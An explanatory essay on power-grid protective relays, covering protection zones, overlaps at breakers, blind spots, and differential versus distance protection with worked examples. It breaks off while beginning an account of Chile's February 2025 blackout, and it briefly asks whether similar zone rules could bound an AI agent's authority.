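# Protection zones and relay coordination in power grids as a model for limiting automatic authority

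## What protective relays are authorised to do

A protective relay measures current or voltage on a power grid and signals a circuit breaker to open when the measurement meets a preset condition. The breaker is a heavy switch built to interrupt currents far larger than normal, and engineers call its automatic opening a trip. Relays cover every major part of a grid: the generators, the transformers, the lines, and the busbars that join them inside a substation. They can cut off a power station or part of a city within a tenth of a second. Nobody approves each trip as it happens, because engineers have authorised it in advance by choosing what each relay measures, which breakers it can open and how long it must wait first.

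### Why a fault leaves no time to ask

Most of this machinery exists because of faults, which are unintended electrical connections, usually short circuits. Lightning or failing equipment can start one. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the reliability standards for the continent's main grids. Its primer, *Reliability Fundamentals of System Protection* (2010), gives as examples a short between neighbouring lines and a short from a line to the ground, and warns that fault currents can be very destructive.

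By Ohm's law, those currents equal the voltage divided by the impedance, which is the opposition a circuit offers to alternating current. In normal use, customers' motors, heaters and lamps provide nearly all of the impedance. A short circuit lets the current bypass them, so only the impedance of the wires and the source limits it.

In a hypothetical line with three substations, A is nearest the source, followed by B and then C, and power flows only in that direction. Each substation has a relay and a breaker at the start of the line leading away from it. The source supplies 7,200 volts, everything upstream of A has an impedance of 1 ohm, and sections A–B and B–C add 1 ohm each. Under normal load, the circuit's total impedance is 36 ohms, and 200 amperes flow through A. A short circuit at C leaves 3 ohms in the path, so the current rises to 2,400 amperes, twelve times normal. A short circuit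 at B produces 3,600 amperes, and one just outside A produces 7,200. The equipment maker GE Vernova says the size of the fault current on real distribution circuits also depends mostly on where the fault is.

Heat in a conductor grows with the square of the current, so the fault at B heats the wires between A and B 324 times as fast as the normal 200 amperes would. Relays must act quickly to limit this damage and to keep the grid's generators turning in step. A nearby fault lowers the voltage, so a generator can no longer send out the power its turbine supplies, and it speeds up. If that goes on too long, the generator falls out of step with the rest and does not recover even after the fault has gone.

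How long a fault can last before it threatens the grid's stability depends on where it is. NERC's *Protection System Reliability* (2009) works through examples with limits of 50 cycles (0.83 seconds), 20 cycles (0.33 seconds) and, for a line at a generating plant, 9 cycles (0.15 seconds). A cycle is one repetition of the alternating current, which takes a sixtieth of a second in North America. Stability may set no time limit for some faults, such as a single wire shorted to ground near the middle of a long line. GE Grid Solutions explains that the grid may be able to transfer more power with that line still connected than with it removed.

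Control room operators cannot act within a limit of 0.15 seconds. GE Vernova's *The Philosophy of Protective Relaying*, a textbook chapter whose latest references date from 1955, already called it unwise to rely on an operator where important equipment needs quick and accurate action. When an abnormal condition develops slowly enough for an operator to correct it, the chapter says the relay should only sound an alarm. Whether a machine or a person acts therefore depends on the time available, not on the value of the equipment.

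### One trip, from sensor to breaker

If a short circuit occurs halfway between B and C, the current through B jumps to 2,880 amperes and the voltage there drops to 1,440 volts, a fifth of the source voltage. These quantities are too large for any relay to take directly, so a current transformer, in effect a coil around the conductor, gives the relay a scaled copy of the current. At a ratio of 600 to 5, the relay receives 24 amperes. A voltage transformer does the same for the voltage. The copies follow the originals as they change, so this step adds almost no delay.

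A microprocessor inside a modern relay samples the copies, perhaps sixteen times per cycle. *Maximizing Line Protection Reliability, Speed, and Sensitivity* (Altuve, Zimmerman and Tziouvaras, 2015) breaks the delay into parts. An input filter takes about 0.04 of a cycle, and the wait for the next sample takes up to 0.063. Most of the delay comes from a digital filter, which typically needs half a cycle or a full cycle of the wave to estimate the size of the current. Using less of the wave gives a faster but rougher estimate, so the relay may act on a fault beyond its intended reach. The relay then closes an output contact, which takes another 4 to 6 milliseconds if the contact is mechanical. Training slides from PJM (2018), a grid operator in the eastern United States, put the operating time of primary relay schemes at about one cycle.

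The relay's contact connects the substation's battery to the breaker's trip coil. The coil releases the mechanism, and the breaker's contacts part. An arc carries the current across the gap until the breaker extinguishes it, which clears the fault. NERC gives a typical time of two cycles for the relay and two for the breaker, or 67 milliseconds from the start of the fault until it is cleared.

### Who decides what a relay may open

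Engineers had made every decision in that sequence beforehand. They had wired the relay at B to one set of current and voltage transformers, so it could measure only at B. They had connected its output to one breaker, so it could not open anything at A or C. They had also entered its settings, chiefly the current above which it acts and how long it waits before acting. That wait can make up most of the time it takes to clear a fault. In another of NERC's examples, a fault at the far end of a line takes 22 cycles to clear, and 18 of them are deliberate delay.

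Planning and protection engineers negotiate the relay settings. The planning engineer calculates how long a fault can last before the grid loses stability, and the protection engineer works out whether the relays can act within that time. Sometimes the relays cannot do so without too many unwanted trips. NERC holds that the planning engineer must then change the grid, for instance by building another line, rather than loosen the rule for the relay.

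The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's 2010 order, *Transmission Relay Loadability Reliability Standard*, approved a standard that requires owners to set certain relays by specific criteria. The relays must detect every fault without limiting the power that lines can carry or interfering with system operators' ability to keep the grid reliable. Operators should decide how to handle a heavily loaded line, and a relay that trips it as if it had a fault takes that decision away from them. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) asks for settings that keep breakers closed through temporary extreme loading if the grid's designers expect the grid to recover.

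When a relay's actions are approved in advance, people can still make errors, but they make them earlier, when they design and configure the scheme. PJM (2025) warns in its training slides that incorrect settings can keep a scheme from operating when it should or make it operate when it should not. T&D World's *A Strong, Reliable Grid* reported that the misoperation rate across North America fell from 8.3 percent in 2016 to 7.1 percent in 2017, with errors in settings, logic or design among the three largest causes. In an even older count, cited by Altuve and colleagues, NERC attributed 28 percent of misoperations to such errors and 20 percent to relay failures.

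After the trip, people regain authority. The relay's record of the fault's location and type helps crews find and repair the damage, and operators decide when to put the line back into service. Automatic reclosing is a narrow exception. Many faults, such as arcs started by lightning, disappear once the current stops, so some schemes close the breaker again after a short pause. If the fault is still there, the breaker trips a second time and, in the scheme that Altuve and colleagues describe, stays open.

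### Missing a fault, or tripping without one

A relay's reliability has two parts. Dependability is the degree of certainty that it will act when required, and security is the degree of certainty that it will not act when action is not required. Increasing one often reduces the other.

Two relays on the same breaker can be wired to reduce either missed faults or false trips, but reducing one increases the other. Suppose each relay misses one fault in a hundred and has a one-in-a-hundred chance of a false trip over some period, and that their failures are independent. If either relay can open the breaker alone, the pair misses only one fault in ten thousand, but the chance of a false trip roughly doubles, to two in a hundred. If both relays must agree, false trips become very rare, but the pair misses about two faults in a hundred.

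Altuve and colleagues estimated the same effect for a complete line, with relays, sensors, batteries, communications and breakers at both ends. The table shows their results, converted to odds and years, for schemes built around a relay that compares the current at the two ends.

| Arrangement at each end of the line | Failure to clear a fault within 6 cycles | Unwanted trips |
|---|---|---|
| One comparing relay plus a simpler second relay | about 1 fault in 930 | one in 75 years |
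| Two comparing relays, either of which can trip | about 1 fault in 6,200 | one in 56 years |
| Three comparing relays, two of which must agree | about 1 fault in 6,250 | one in 330 years |

Duplicating relays reduces missed faults by a factor of more than six but makes unwanted trips about a third more frequent. Voting among three relays avoids this trade-off but requires three sets of nearly all the equipment. It misses only slightly fewer faults than two relays do, because almost all the remaining risk comes from breakers failing to interrupt the current, which extra relays don't prevent.

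Employees of Schweitzer Engineering Laboratories, which sells relays, wrote the paper, and they calculated these results from assumed failure rates for each component rather than from field counts. The results also depend on the relays failing independently. The paper summarises an earlier study of a different pair of duplicate schemes, in which allowing for flaws common to both relays raised the figure for missed faults sevenfold, from 168 to 1,178 per million.

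A relay can fail to trip or trip too late, or it can trip when it shouldn't. According to GE Vernova's old chapter, the first kind of failure had been "by far the worse offender" where major shutdowns had followed from one or the other. Altuve and colleagues write that protection engineers still lean that way because a grid usually has spare paths and can tolerate losing a healthy line, but that this is changing as grids run closer to their limits. By 2009 NERC was attributing recent major disturbances to both kinds of failure, so the old preference looks more like a habit from when grids had more spare capacity than a rule that always holds. The line from A to C has no spare path, so a false trip at A blacks out everything beyond it.

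Utilities can swing between favouring dependability and favouring security. Pond, Lu and Mack (2009), in *Dependability Versus Security*, describe the typical pattern, in which a relay misses a fault and the utility makes its relays more sensitive. After some years without incident, a relay trips for no good reason, and the first instinct is to undo the change.

Dependability and security don't cover how much a correct trip disconnects. The 2,880 amperes feeding the fault between B and C also pass through A, so the relay at A measures practically the same current as the relay at B. Opening the breaker at A would clear the fault, but it would also black out B's customers, whose supply is sound. Selectivity means disconnecting only what is necessary to remove the fault, which here is the section beyond B. Speed means doing so before the damage spreads or the generators fall out of step. Selectivity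 and speed conflict because the simplest way to let the relay at B trip first is to delay the relay at A.

Protection engineers limit a relay's authority by place and by order. Each protection system is responsible for isolating one part of the network, called its protection zone, and neighbouring zones deliberately overlap where they meet. Engineers also decide beforehand which relay acts first and which acts only if the first one fails.

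An AI agent, meaning an AI system that acts through software tools rather than only producing text, can also act faster than a person can review each step. Could rules about where and in what order such a system acts limit what it may do on its own?

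## Drawing zones that overlap at circuit breakers

To decide what each relay may disconnect, a protection engineer starts with a one-line diagram, a map of the grid that shows the three wires of each circuit as a single line. The engineer draws a boundary around each generator, transformer, busbar and line to mark its protection zone. Under the rule in GE Vernova's old textbook chapter, a fault anywhere in a zone opens all the breakers in that zone and no others.

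Zone boundaries are at breakers because a relay can disconnect equipment only by opening a breaker. If a zone ended halfway along a line, its relay might correctly locate a fault in its half, but it would still have to disconnect the whole line. Utilities occasionally leave out the breaker between two neighbouring pieces of equipment to save money, and then a fault in either one disconnects both.

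A hypothetical substation has a left and a right busbar, joined by a tie breaker. Three lines leave each busbar, each through its own breaker. Every line leads to another station with generators behind it, so a fault can draw current from both ends of a line. A short circuit on one line opens the breaker at each end of that line, and the other five lines keep running. A short circuit on the left busbar opens the three line breakers on that side and the tie breaker, while the right busbar and its three lines stay in service.

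### Why neighbouring zones overlap

A busbar relay can detect a fault by adding up the currents that enter and leave the busbar, because any missing current must be flowing into a fault. Current transformers measure these currents and circuit breakers disconnect the busbar, so the relay's zone has two kinds of edge. ENTSO-E's *Busbar Protection* (2019), a guide from the association of Europe's transmission operators, puts the measuring edge at the current transformer and the tripping edge at the breaker. The two devices are close together but not at the same point, so a fault can occur on the conductor between them.

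Engineers usually put current transformers on both sides of the breaker. The line's relay uses the one on the busbar side, and the busbar's relay uses the one on the line side, so both zones include the breaker. If each relay used the nearer current transformer instead, a fault inside the breaker would lie outside both zones, and neither relay would trip.

The drawback is that a fault in the overlap trips both zones. Suppose a short circuit occurs between the breaker of a left-hand line and the current transformer on its line side. Opening that breaker and the one at the far end of the line would clear the fault. But the busbar's relay also detects it and opens the other two line breakers and the tie breaker. Five breakers open instead of two, and the left busbar loses power even though the fault wasn't on it.

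GE Vernova's chapter calls the overlap "the lesser of the two evils", since no relay would clear a fault in a gap between zones. It also says the overlap is short and faults there are unlikely. The consequences are worse at the tie breaker, where the two busbar zones overlap, because a fault there trips both busbars at once and the substation loses all six lines.

### Breakers with a current transformer on one side

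Many breakers have a current transformer on only one side, mainly because of cost. In a dead-tank breaker, the contacts sit inside a grounded metal tank, and the conductors enter through insulated bushings. Manufacturers can fit ring-shaped current transformers around the bushings on both sides. A live-tank breaker has its contacts in a chamber at line voltage on top of an insulating column, so the utility must buy free-standing current transformers.

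In *Reliable Busbar and Breaker Failure Protection With Advanced Zone Selection*, Guzmán, Labuschagne and Qin (2004) call free-standing current transformers very expensive at transmission voltages. Each side of a breaker needs three, one for each wire, so equipping only one side takes three instead of six. In *Feature #578*, a proposal to extend an industry communication standard, Falk states that most tie breakers do not have current transformers on both sides.

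Suppose the tie breaker in the example has only one current transformer, located between the breaker and the right busbar. A short circuit occurs between the breaker and the current transformer, and each of the six lines feeds 2,000 amperes into the fault.

The left busbar's relay measures 6,000 amperes entering from its own lines and another 6,000 entering through the current transformer. No current leaves, so the relay detects a fault inside its zone and opens the three left-hand line breakers and the tie breaker. This stops the current from the left, but the fault is on the right-hand side of the tie breaker, so the three right-hand lines continue to feed it 6,000 amperes.

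The right busbar's relay measures 6,000 amperes coming in from its lines and 6,000 going out through the current transformer. These sum to zero, as they would for a fault outside its zone, so the relay doesn't trip. The substation has lost the other busbar, which could have stayed in service, and the fault is still there.

ABB's *Application manual* for a busbar relay describes the same problem on ordinary lines. If the current transformer is on the line side of the breaker, the busbar's relay detects a fault between the two and disconnects the busbar, but current still arrives from the far end of the line. The line's own relay treats the fault as outside its zone. If the current transformer is on the busbar side, the line's relay detects the fault and opens the line's breaker, but the busbar continues to feed the fault. Engineers call the stretch between the breaker and the current transformer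 a blind spot or dead zone. One relay does detect a fault there, but the breakers it opens don't cut off every source of current.

### Clearing a fault in the blind spot

The most direct remedy is to let the relay that detects the fault trip breakers in the neighbouring zone too. GE Vernova's chapter describes this for metal-clad switchgear, where breakers sit in compact steel cabinets and space is short. This method adds no deliberate delay, but the relay can't distinguish a fault in the blind spot from any other fault in its zone, so it opens the extra breakers every time. At the tie breaker, any fault on the left busbar would therefore disconnect both busbars, which would defeat the purpose of having two.

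Breaker-failure protection can also clear the fault. It opens the neighbouring breakers when a breaker has received a trip signal but current continues to flow. In the example, the tie breaker has opened correctly, but its current transformer still carries 6,000 amperes, as if the breaker had stuck. When the timer runs out, after about 250 milliseconds in ENTSO-E's description, the right-hand breakers open. ENTSO-E accepts this cheap arrangement only where neither stability nor the loss of supply is a problem. The delay alone is longer than the 150 milliseconds that NERC gave as the limit for a fault on a line at a generating plant.

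Blind-spot logic can be faster. Once the tie breaker opens, the busbar relays ignore the reading from its current transformer. The right busbar's relay then measures 6,000 amperes coming in and none going out, so it trips. ABB gives a delay of at least 150 milliseconds for this method. Its version also ignores the current transformer when either busbar's protection operates, so it still works if the tie breaker sticks. Blind-spot logic can't keep the left busbar in service, because that busbar has already tripped.

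Keeping one busbar in service when a fault occurs at the tie breaker requires current transformers on both sides of the breaker and a different way of connecting them. Each busbar's zone ends at the nearer current transformer, and the tie breaker gets a small zone of its own. If a fault occurs in that zone, the relay first opens only the tie breaker. It then removes both of the tie breaker's current transformers from the busbar sums, so only the busbar still feeding the fault shows an imbalance and trips.

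Guzmán and colleagues have the relay wait five cycles after the tie breaker opens before it removes the current transformers from its calculation. A faster setting removes them within four cycles (67 milliseconds) of the start of the fault, but Guzmán and colleagues advise using it with care. If the relay removes the current transformers while the tie breaker is still interrupting the current, it also measures an imbalance on the healthy busbar and can trip that busbar too.

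The table compares what happens when a fault occurs between the tie breaker and a current transformer.

| Arrangement at the tie breaker | Busbars lost | Approximate added delay |
|---|---|---|
| Current transformers on both sides, busbar zones overlapping | Both | None |
| Current transformers on both sides, tie breaker in its own zone | One | 0.1 seconds |
| Current transformer on one side, breaker-failure timer | Both | 0.25 seconds |
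| Current transformer on one side, dropped from the sums when the breaker opens | Both | At least 0.15 seconds |

These are design figures from manufacturers and grid operators, not measurements from faults. They show that the second set of current transformers lets the engineer choose between speed and selectivity. With only one set, the substation loses both busbars and the fault also takes longer to clear.

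On a line with its current transformer on the line side, no breaker in the substation can stop the current from the far end. The substation has to send a trip signal, called a transfer trip, to the breaker there. ENTSO-E distinguishes between sending it as soon as the busbar's relay operates and sending it only after the breaker-failure timer has run out. The immediate signal adds only the time it takes to reach the far end and open the breaker, but it goes out for every busbar fault, including those the local breakers have already cleared.

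This does little harm on a line with two ends, because the line can't carry power through once one end is open. A line with a third end may still be supplying customers, so ENTSO-E generally prefers the delayed signal there, unless the delay would make generators unstable.

A fault can also occur in the blind spot when the line's breaker is already open but the far end is still live. End-fault protection keeps the busbar's relay from counting the current flowing towards this fault and tripping a healthy busbar. In ABB's design, the relay starts ignoring the line's current transformer about 400 milliseconds after the breaker opens if the line is a cable or feeds a transformer. For an overhead line, it waits for the longest pause before automatic reclosing plus another 300 milliseconds.

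A separate overcurrent function then monitors the blind spot and, after about 40 milliseconds of fault current, sends a trip signal only to the far end. The longer wait has normally ended before a fault begins, so it doesn't delay clearing that fault.

### Choosing the size of a zone

Smaller zones limit how much a fault disconnects. *Tutorial* (Steenkamp, Labuschagne and Stokes-Waller, 2007) gives the example of a large substation divided into four busbar zones, where a busbar fault disconnects a quarter of the station instead of all of it. But every extra boundary needs another breaker and more current transformers, and creates another overlap or blind spot where a fault can disconnect two zones.

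Relay requirements also differ between types of equipment. Busbar faults usually produce very large currents, so a busbar relay can be fairly insensitive. Its main difficulty is avoiding false trips when large currents pass through the busbar to a fault elsewhere. A fault in part of a transformer's winding may produce little current at first but still do severe damage. If one zone covered both, its relay would need settings that suited neither very well.

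The relay's hardware can also limit how many circuits a zone covers. Steenkamp and colleagues assume a relay with 18 current inputs and use three such relays per station, one for each wire. A station with too many circuits for one set of three relays needs a second set, and its busbars must have breakers where they are divided between the two sets.

By one count, a short circuit can involve ten combinations of wires and ground. If one of three relays fails, the other two still detect nine of them. If six relays cover two separate halves, with ten combinations in each, one failure leaves 19 of the 20 detectable. But these figures treat every combination as equally likely, and the undetected one is a short from a single wire to ground, the most common kind of fault on most grids.

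### Busbar zones that change with switching

In many substations, operators can move a line from one busbar to another, for instance to free a busbar for maintenance. They use disconnectors, switches that isolate equipment but can't interrupt a fault current. After the move, the line's current belongs in the new busbar's sum, and the line's breaker must open for faults on that busbar. Modern relays make both changes automatically.

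In the method Guzmán and colleagues describe, the relay treats each busbar as a point and each closed disconnector between busbars as a link, and every group of linked points becomes one protection zone. In their example with four busbars, closing one disconnector leaves three zones. The relay then leaves the breaker that used to separate the two merged busbars out of its calculation, because the breaker's current now leaves and enters the same zone.

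Such a merger also happens briefly when operators move a live line from one busbar to the other. They close the tie breaker, connect the line to both busbars, and then disconnect it from the old one. Suppose 1,000 amperes arrive on that line at the left busbar and leave on another line from the right busbar. If the current splits as Steenkamp and colleagues assume, 400 amperes cross through the tie breaker and 600 through the line's second disconnector, where no current transformer measures them. The left busbar's relay then measures 600 amperes more entering than leaving, and the right busbar's relay measures 600 more leaving than entering, so both could trip without a fault. Treating the two busbars as one zone prevents this, because 1,000 amperes enter the zone and 1,000 leave it. Until the move is finished, though, a real fault on either busbar disconnects both.

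Small auxiliary contacts attached to each disconnector's mechanism signal its position to the relay. The relay must include a current in its sums before the main contacts come close enough for an arc to form, and keep including it until the arc has gone out. In the design that Guzmán and colleagues describe, the relay therefore treats a disconnector as closed unless a contact confirms that it is open. A broken wire also reads as closed, which could merge two zones and make a later trip larger than necessary, but won't leave a flowing current out of the sums. The relay raises an alarm if the contacts still show an intermediate position after five seconds.

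A tie breaker raises a similar problem when it closes. Guzmán and colleagues describe a crew that has left grounding straps on a dead busbar. An operator closes the tie breaker from the live side, and fault current flows through it into the straps. If the live busbar's relay isn't yet including the tie breaker's current transformer in its calculation, it measures current coming in and none going out, and it trips the healthy busbar. To prevent this, the relay should include the transformer as soon as the operator gives the command to close, without waiting for a signal that the breaker has closed.

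Many schemes add a check zone, a second sum that covers the whole substation and doesn't depend on the disconnectors' positions. The busbar's relay can trip only if both sums show a fault. Labuschagne, Moxley and colleagues (2012), in *Low-Impedance Bus Differential*, recommend a check zone because a faulty auxiliary contact can distort a busbar's own sum but not the check zone's.

A check zone can interfere with blind-spot logic. Steenkamp and colleagues describe a large station in which two relay systems, each with its own check zone, meet at a breaker with only one current transformer. After a fault in the blind spot, the breaker opens and the second system removes the current transformer from its busbar sum, as intended. But its check zone doesn't use the breaker's position, so it still counts that current as leaving and blocks the trip. Their remedy is a signal from the first system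 that temporarily replaces the second check zone's permission to trip.

### Checking that every point is covered

According to GE Vernova's chapter, every part of a system should have some protection, even where a fault is unlikely and the only protection is a backup relay. An engineer can check this on the one-line diagram by placing an imaginary fault on each stretch of conductor and inside each breaker. For each fault, the engineer finds a relay whose current transformers enclose it, marks all the breakers that relay controls as open, and looks for any source that can still feed the fault.

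The tie breaker shows why finding a relay that detects the fault isn't enough. If there are current transformers on both sides of the breaker and each busbar relay uses the nearer one, a fault inside the breaker is outside both busbar zones and needs a third relay. With a single current transformer, every point is inside one busbar zone or the other, but a source still feeds the fault after the first set of breakers has opened. The engineer then has to identify which remedy removes that source and add its delay to the clearing time.

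The check has to cover each breaker both open and closed, and every disconnector arrangement operators may use, including the moment when a line is connected to both busbars. Engineers must also confirm that the installed wiring matches the diagram, because connecting a relay to the wrong current transformer can turn an overlap into a gap.

Operators normally can't shut down a whole substation for such a test. ENTSO-E suggests, as one option, moving the lines under test to an empty busbar and injecting small test currents into the relay, though this could still trip the busbar in service.

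## Choosing how a relay recognises faults in its own zone

The boundary on the one-line diagram determines which breakers a relay may open. The relay must then use only currents and voltages to work out whether a fault lies inside that boundary. Engineers have two broad methods for this. Unit protection compares measurements from every end of the zone and responds only to faults between those ends. Non-unit protection measures at one place and uses the current, impedance or elapsed time to infer whether the relay should clear the fault.

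Busbar relays that add up currents are a form of unit protection. They are easy to build because all the current transformers are in the same substation. But the two ends of a transmission line can be a hundred kilometres apart, so the choice of method matters most on lines.

### Comparing the current at both ends

Differential protection applies the busbar relay's sum to other equipment. It is based on Kirchhoff's current law, by which the current entering a protection zone must equal the current leaving it, unless some of it has another path, such as a fault (Hostetler, Thompson and Hargrave, 2024, *Useful Applications for Differential Relays With Both KCL and ATB 87 Elements*).

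Real measurements never balance exactly, so the relay can't trip on every difference. It calculates an operating current, which is the sum of the currents at the two ends, counting current into the zone as positive and current out as negative. It also calculates a restraint current, which reflects how much current is flowing overall. Here that is the average size of the two currents. The relay trips if the operating current exceeds both a small fixed minimum and a set percentage of the restraint current, called the slope:

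|I₁ + I₂| > slope × (|I₁| + |I₂|) / 2

Hostetler and colleagues use the sum of the two sizes instead of the average, so a slope of 15 percent in their formula equals 30 percent in this one. The table shows three worked cases at 30 percent.

| Case | Currents the relay receives | Operating current | Restraint current | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary load | 1,000 A in, 990 A out | 10 A | 995 A | 298.5 A | No trip |
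| Fault inside the zone | 5,000 A in, 2,000 A in | 7,000 A | 3,500 A | 1,050 A | Trip |
| Fault outside, one current transformer saturated | 10,000 A in, 7,500 A out | 2,500 A | 8,750 A | 2,625 A | No trip |

The fault inside the zone is easy to recognise because both ends feed it and their currents add. The operating current is nearly seven times the threshold.

The margin is much smaller for the fault outside the zone. The current is actually 10,000 amperes at both ends of the line. But the iron core of a current transformer can carry only a limited amount of magnetism, and when a large fault current saturates it, the transformer's output is too low. One end reads 7,500 amperes, and the relay does not trip, by a margin of 125 amperes. If the reading dropped below about 7,390 amperes, the relay would trip a healthy line.

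A larger error is quite possible. Lampe, Corpuz and colleagues (2021), in *Line Current Measurement at Dual-Breaker Terminals*, cite a working assumption of 50 percent error for reasonably sized current transformers when an engineer lacks the data for a proper calculation. With half the current missing, the difference would be 5,000 amperes, above the threshold of 2,250, and the relay would trip.

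A steeper slope would prevent this, but it would also make the relay miss weak faults. Suppose a high-resistance fault diverts 400 amperes from a loaded line, so that 1,200 amperes enter and 800 leave. The restraint current is 1,000 amperes. With a slope of 30 percent, the relay trips when the difference exceeds 300 amperes, so it detects the fault. A slope of 50 percent raises that threshold to 500 amperes, and the relay misses it. Many relays therefore use a gentle slope at ordinary currents and a steeper one at high currents, where saturation is likely.

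Some differences in current are real but harmless. A long line or cable acts as a capacitor and draws a charging current along its length, so the currents at its ends differ even when nothing is wrong, and the engineer has to allow for this in the settings. Surge arresters, which divert lightning to the ground, also cause a brief difference, and modern relays wait a little longer to avoid tripping on it.

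Transformers need a different calculation because their windings transfer power through a magnetic core and may not be electrically connected. The relay multiplies the current on each side by that side's number of turns and compares the results. If one side has ten times as many turns as the other, 100 amperes on the first side balance 1,000 on the second.

When an operator energises a transformer, though, a large magnetising current can flow into one side and not out of the other. The relay has to distinguish this inrush from a fault by the shape of its wave, which takes time. A second setting trips quickly without that check, but it must be higher than the largest inrush, so it misses smaller faults. Some utilities let one transformer relay also cover the short stretch of busbar beside the transformer, which unnecessarily delays tripping for faults there. Hostetler and colleagues, who work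 for a relay manufacturer, recommend using one relay with separate differential calculations for the transformer and the busbar.

Differential protection doesn't have to wait for any other relay, because it never responds to a fault that another relay should clear. But on a line, each relay needs measurements from the far end and must compare readings from the same instant. Relays without a shared clock typically time a message's round trip and take half of it as the delay in each direction. If the signal takes 2 milliseconds longer one way than the other, the relay compares readings taken 1 millisecond apart, which is 18 degrees of the wave on a 50-hertz grid. On a healthy line carrying 1,000 amperes, it would then calculate a false difference of 313 amperes, just over the 300-ampere threshold.

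### Estimating the distance from one end

A distance relay uses measurements only from its own end of the line. It divides the voltage by the current, and during a fault the result, Z = V/I, is the impedance of the line between the relay and the fault. That impedance is proportional to the length of that stretch, so it gives the distance to the fault.

In the earlier example with substations A, B and C, a fault halfway between B and C sends 2,880 amperes through B and lowers the voltage there to 1,440 volts. The ratio of voltage to current is 0.5 ohms, half of the 1 ohm between B and C. If generators shut down and the impedance upstream of A doubles to 2 ohms, the current falls to 2,057 amperes and the voltage to 1,029 volts, but the ratio is still 0.5 ohms. A relay that measured only current might need new settings. Under normal load the ratio at B is 34 ohms, so a relay that measures the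 ratio can easily tell load from a fault.

The difficulty comes at the far end of the line. Suppose one 10-ohm line runs from station P to station Q, and another from Q to station R. The relay at P acts on any impedance below a set limit, called its reach. With a reach of 10 ohms, it should act on a fault just before Q, at 9.9 ohms, but not on one just after Q, at 10.1 ohms. Errors in the current and voltage transformers, and in the engineer's figure for the line's impedance, can easily exceed that difference.

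Engineers therefore give the relay at least two reaches. They set distance zone 1 near 80 percent of the line, or 8 ohms, and let it trip without deliberate delay. The relay would have to underestimate the impedance by a fifth to trip wrongly for a fault at Q. They set distance zone 2 at 120 percent or more, here 12 ohms, so that it still covers the whole line if the relay overestimates the impedance by a fifth. Because zone 2 also covers Q's busbar and the first part of the line to R, they delay its trip long enough for the relays there to act first.

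A matching relay at Q covers the line from the other end. For a fault in the middle 60 percent, both relays trip immediately. For a fault in the 20 percent nearest either station, the nearer relay trips immediately but the farther one trips after a delay, and until then the fault keeps drawing current from the farther relay's end.

Other sources at Q distort the estimate. Suppose a fault occurs 2 ohms beyond Q on the line to R. The relay at P measures 1,000 amperes, and other lines at Q add 2,000, so 3,000 amperes flow through the last 2 ohms. The voltage at P is then 1,000 × 10 plus 3,000 × 2, or 16,000 volts. The relay divides this by its own 1,000 amperes and gets 16 ohms, which is well outside its 12-ohm reach, although the fault is only 12 ohms away.

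Engineers call this the infeed effect. When twice the relay's current joins at Q, distance zone 2 covers only two-thirds of an ohm of the next line instead of 2 ohms. The engineer could raise the setting to 16 ohms, but the relay would then reach 6 ohms into the next line whenever the other sources were out of service. Infeed at Q doesn't affect faults between P and Q, so the relay still covers its own line but loses part of its ability to back up the relays beyond Q.

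The size of the impedance also doesn't indicate a fault's direction, because it is the same for a fault 2 ohms behind the relay as for one 2 ohms ahead. The relay therefore compares the angle of the current with a reference to find the direction. At stations that connect a line through two breakers, the relay gets the line's current by adding the readings from two sets of current transformers, and saturation in those transformers can reverse the result.

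Lampe and colleagues give an example of a fault on the busbar behind the relay. A local source sends 20 amperes through the first breaker and the line contributes 5, so the second breaker carries 25. The relay should calculate that 5 amperes are flowing from the line towards the busbar. If the second breaker's current transformer saturates and outputs only 10 amperes, the relay instead calculates that 10 amperes are flowing the other way, as if the fault were on the line.

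This happened on the Lower Colorado River Authority's grid in Texas on 8 September 2018. Lightning broke an insulator, and a dead conductor fell across a live busbar. The busbar's relay tripped correctly, but the backup relay on a healthy line also tripped, while that line's primary relay did not. Lampe and colleagues point out that the same false reading can also trip a line differential relay, so unit protection does not rule out false trips caused by bad current measurements.

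### Letting two distance relays exchange a signal

Two distance relays, one at each end of a line between P and Q, can avoid the delay for faults near the ends by exchanging a single yes-or-no signal. If a fault lies between P and Q, both relays detect it ahead of them, in the direction of the line. If it lies beyond Q, the relay at P still detects it ahead, but the relay at Q detects it behind.

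In a permissive scheme, a relay that detects a fault within distance zone 2 sends permission to the far end of the line. Each relay trips at once if it detects the fault and receives permission. In a blocking scheme, a relay that detects a fault behind it sends a blocking signal. A relay that detects a fault ahead waits briefly and trips unless that signal arrives.

Suppose a fault is 9 ohms from P and 1 ohm from Q. On its own, the relay at P would wait for its distance zone 2 timer, but under either scheme it trips almost immediately. If the fault is 11 ohms from P, it is within that relay's 12-ohm reach but beyond Q. The relay at Q then either sends no permissive signal or sends a blocking signal, so the relay at P does not trip immediately.

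If the channel fails, a permissive scheme loses its fast trip and falls back on the timer. A blocking scheme still clears faults on the line quickly, but it also trips for the fault 1 ohm beyond Q because the blocking signal never arrives. Permissive schemes therefore favour security, while blocking schemes favour dependability. Where the signal travels along the power line itself, a fault on that line may interrupt it, which is a good reason to use blocking.

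Neither scheme helps if a relay gets the fault's direction wrong. Lampe and colleagues suggest logic that briefly holds a relay's first "behind" result. Current transformers take a moment to saturate, so the first result is usually right, and holding it keeps the relay from sending permission when the reading reverses.

### Sharp boundaries and useful overlap

The table compares these methods on a line with two ends.

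| | Differential | Distance alone | Distance with a signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the ends exchange | Current measurements from the same instant | Nothing | A yes-or-no signal |
| Where immediate tripping ends | At the current transformers | Near 80 percent of the line | At the two stations |
| If the channel fails | Differential protection stops | No effect | Permissive trips more slowly; blocking may trip for faults beyond the line |
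| Backup for neighbouring equipment | None | Yes, after a delay | Yes, after a delay |

A differential relay gives no backup because its boundary is sharp. When a fault occurs beyond Q, the current that enters the line at P leaves it at Q, so the relay calculates almost no difference. It won't trip however long the fault lasts, even if the breaker that should have cleared it is stuck. A distance relay at P can clear that fault because its zone 2 extends past its own line. The boundary of zone 2 is imprecise and shifts with infeed, but the overlap gives neighbouring equipment some backup.

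Many utilities install both methods, often in the same relay. The relay can then use differential protection for speed and keep its distance settings in case the channel fails, though using both usually causes more false trips.

### How healthy lines tripped in Chile

On 25 February 2025, when Chile's national grid collapsed, both methods tripped lines that had no fault. Two parallel 500-kilovolt circuits between the Nueva Maitencillo and Nueva Pan de Azúcar substations were carrying about 1,800 megawatts south that afternoon. *Chilean Grid Blackout of February 2025* (Velar, 2025), a presentation by a manager at the national grid coordinator, puts this at 90 percent of the line's capacity. The coordinator's investigation, *Estudio para análisis de falla EAF 089/2025* (2025), found that the grid was stable and could have lost any single circuit without the disturbance spreading.

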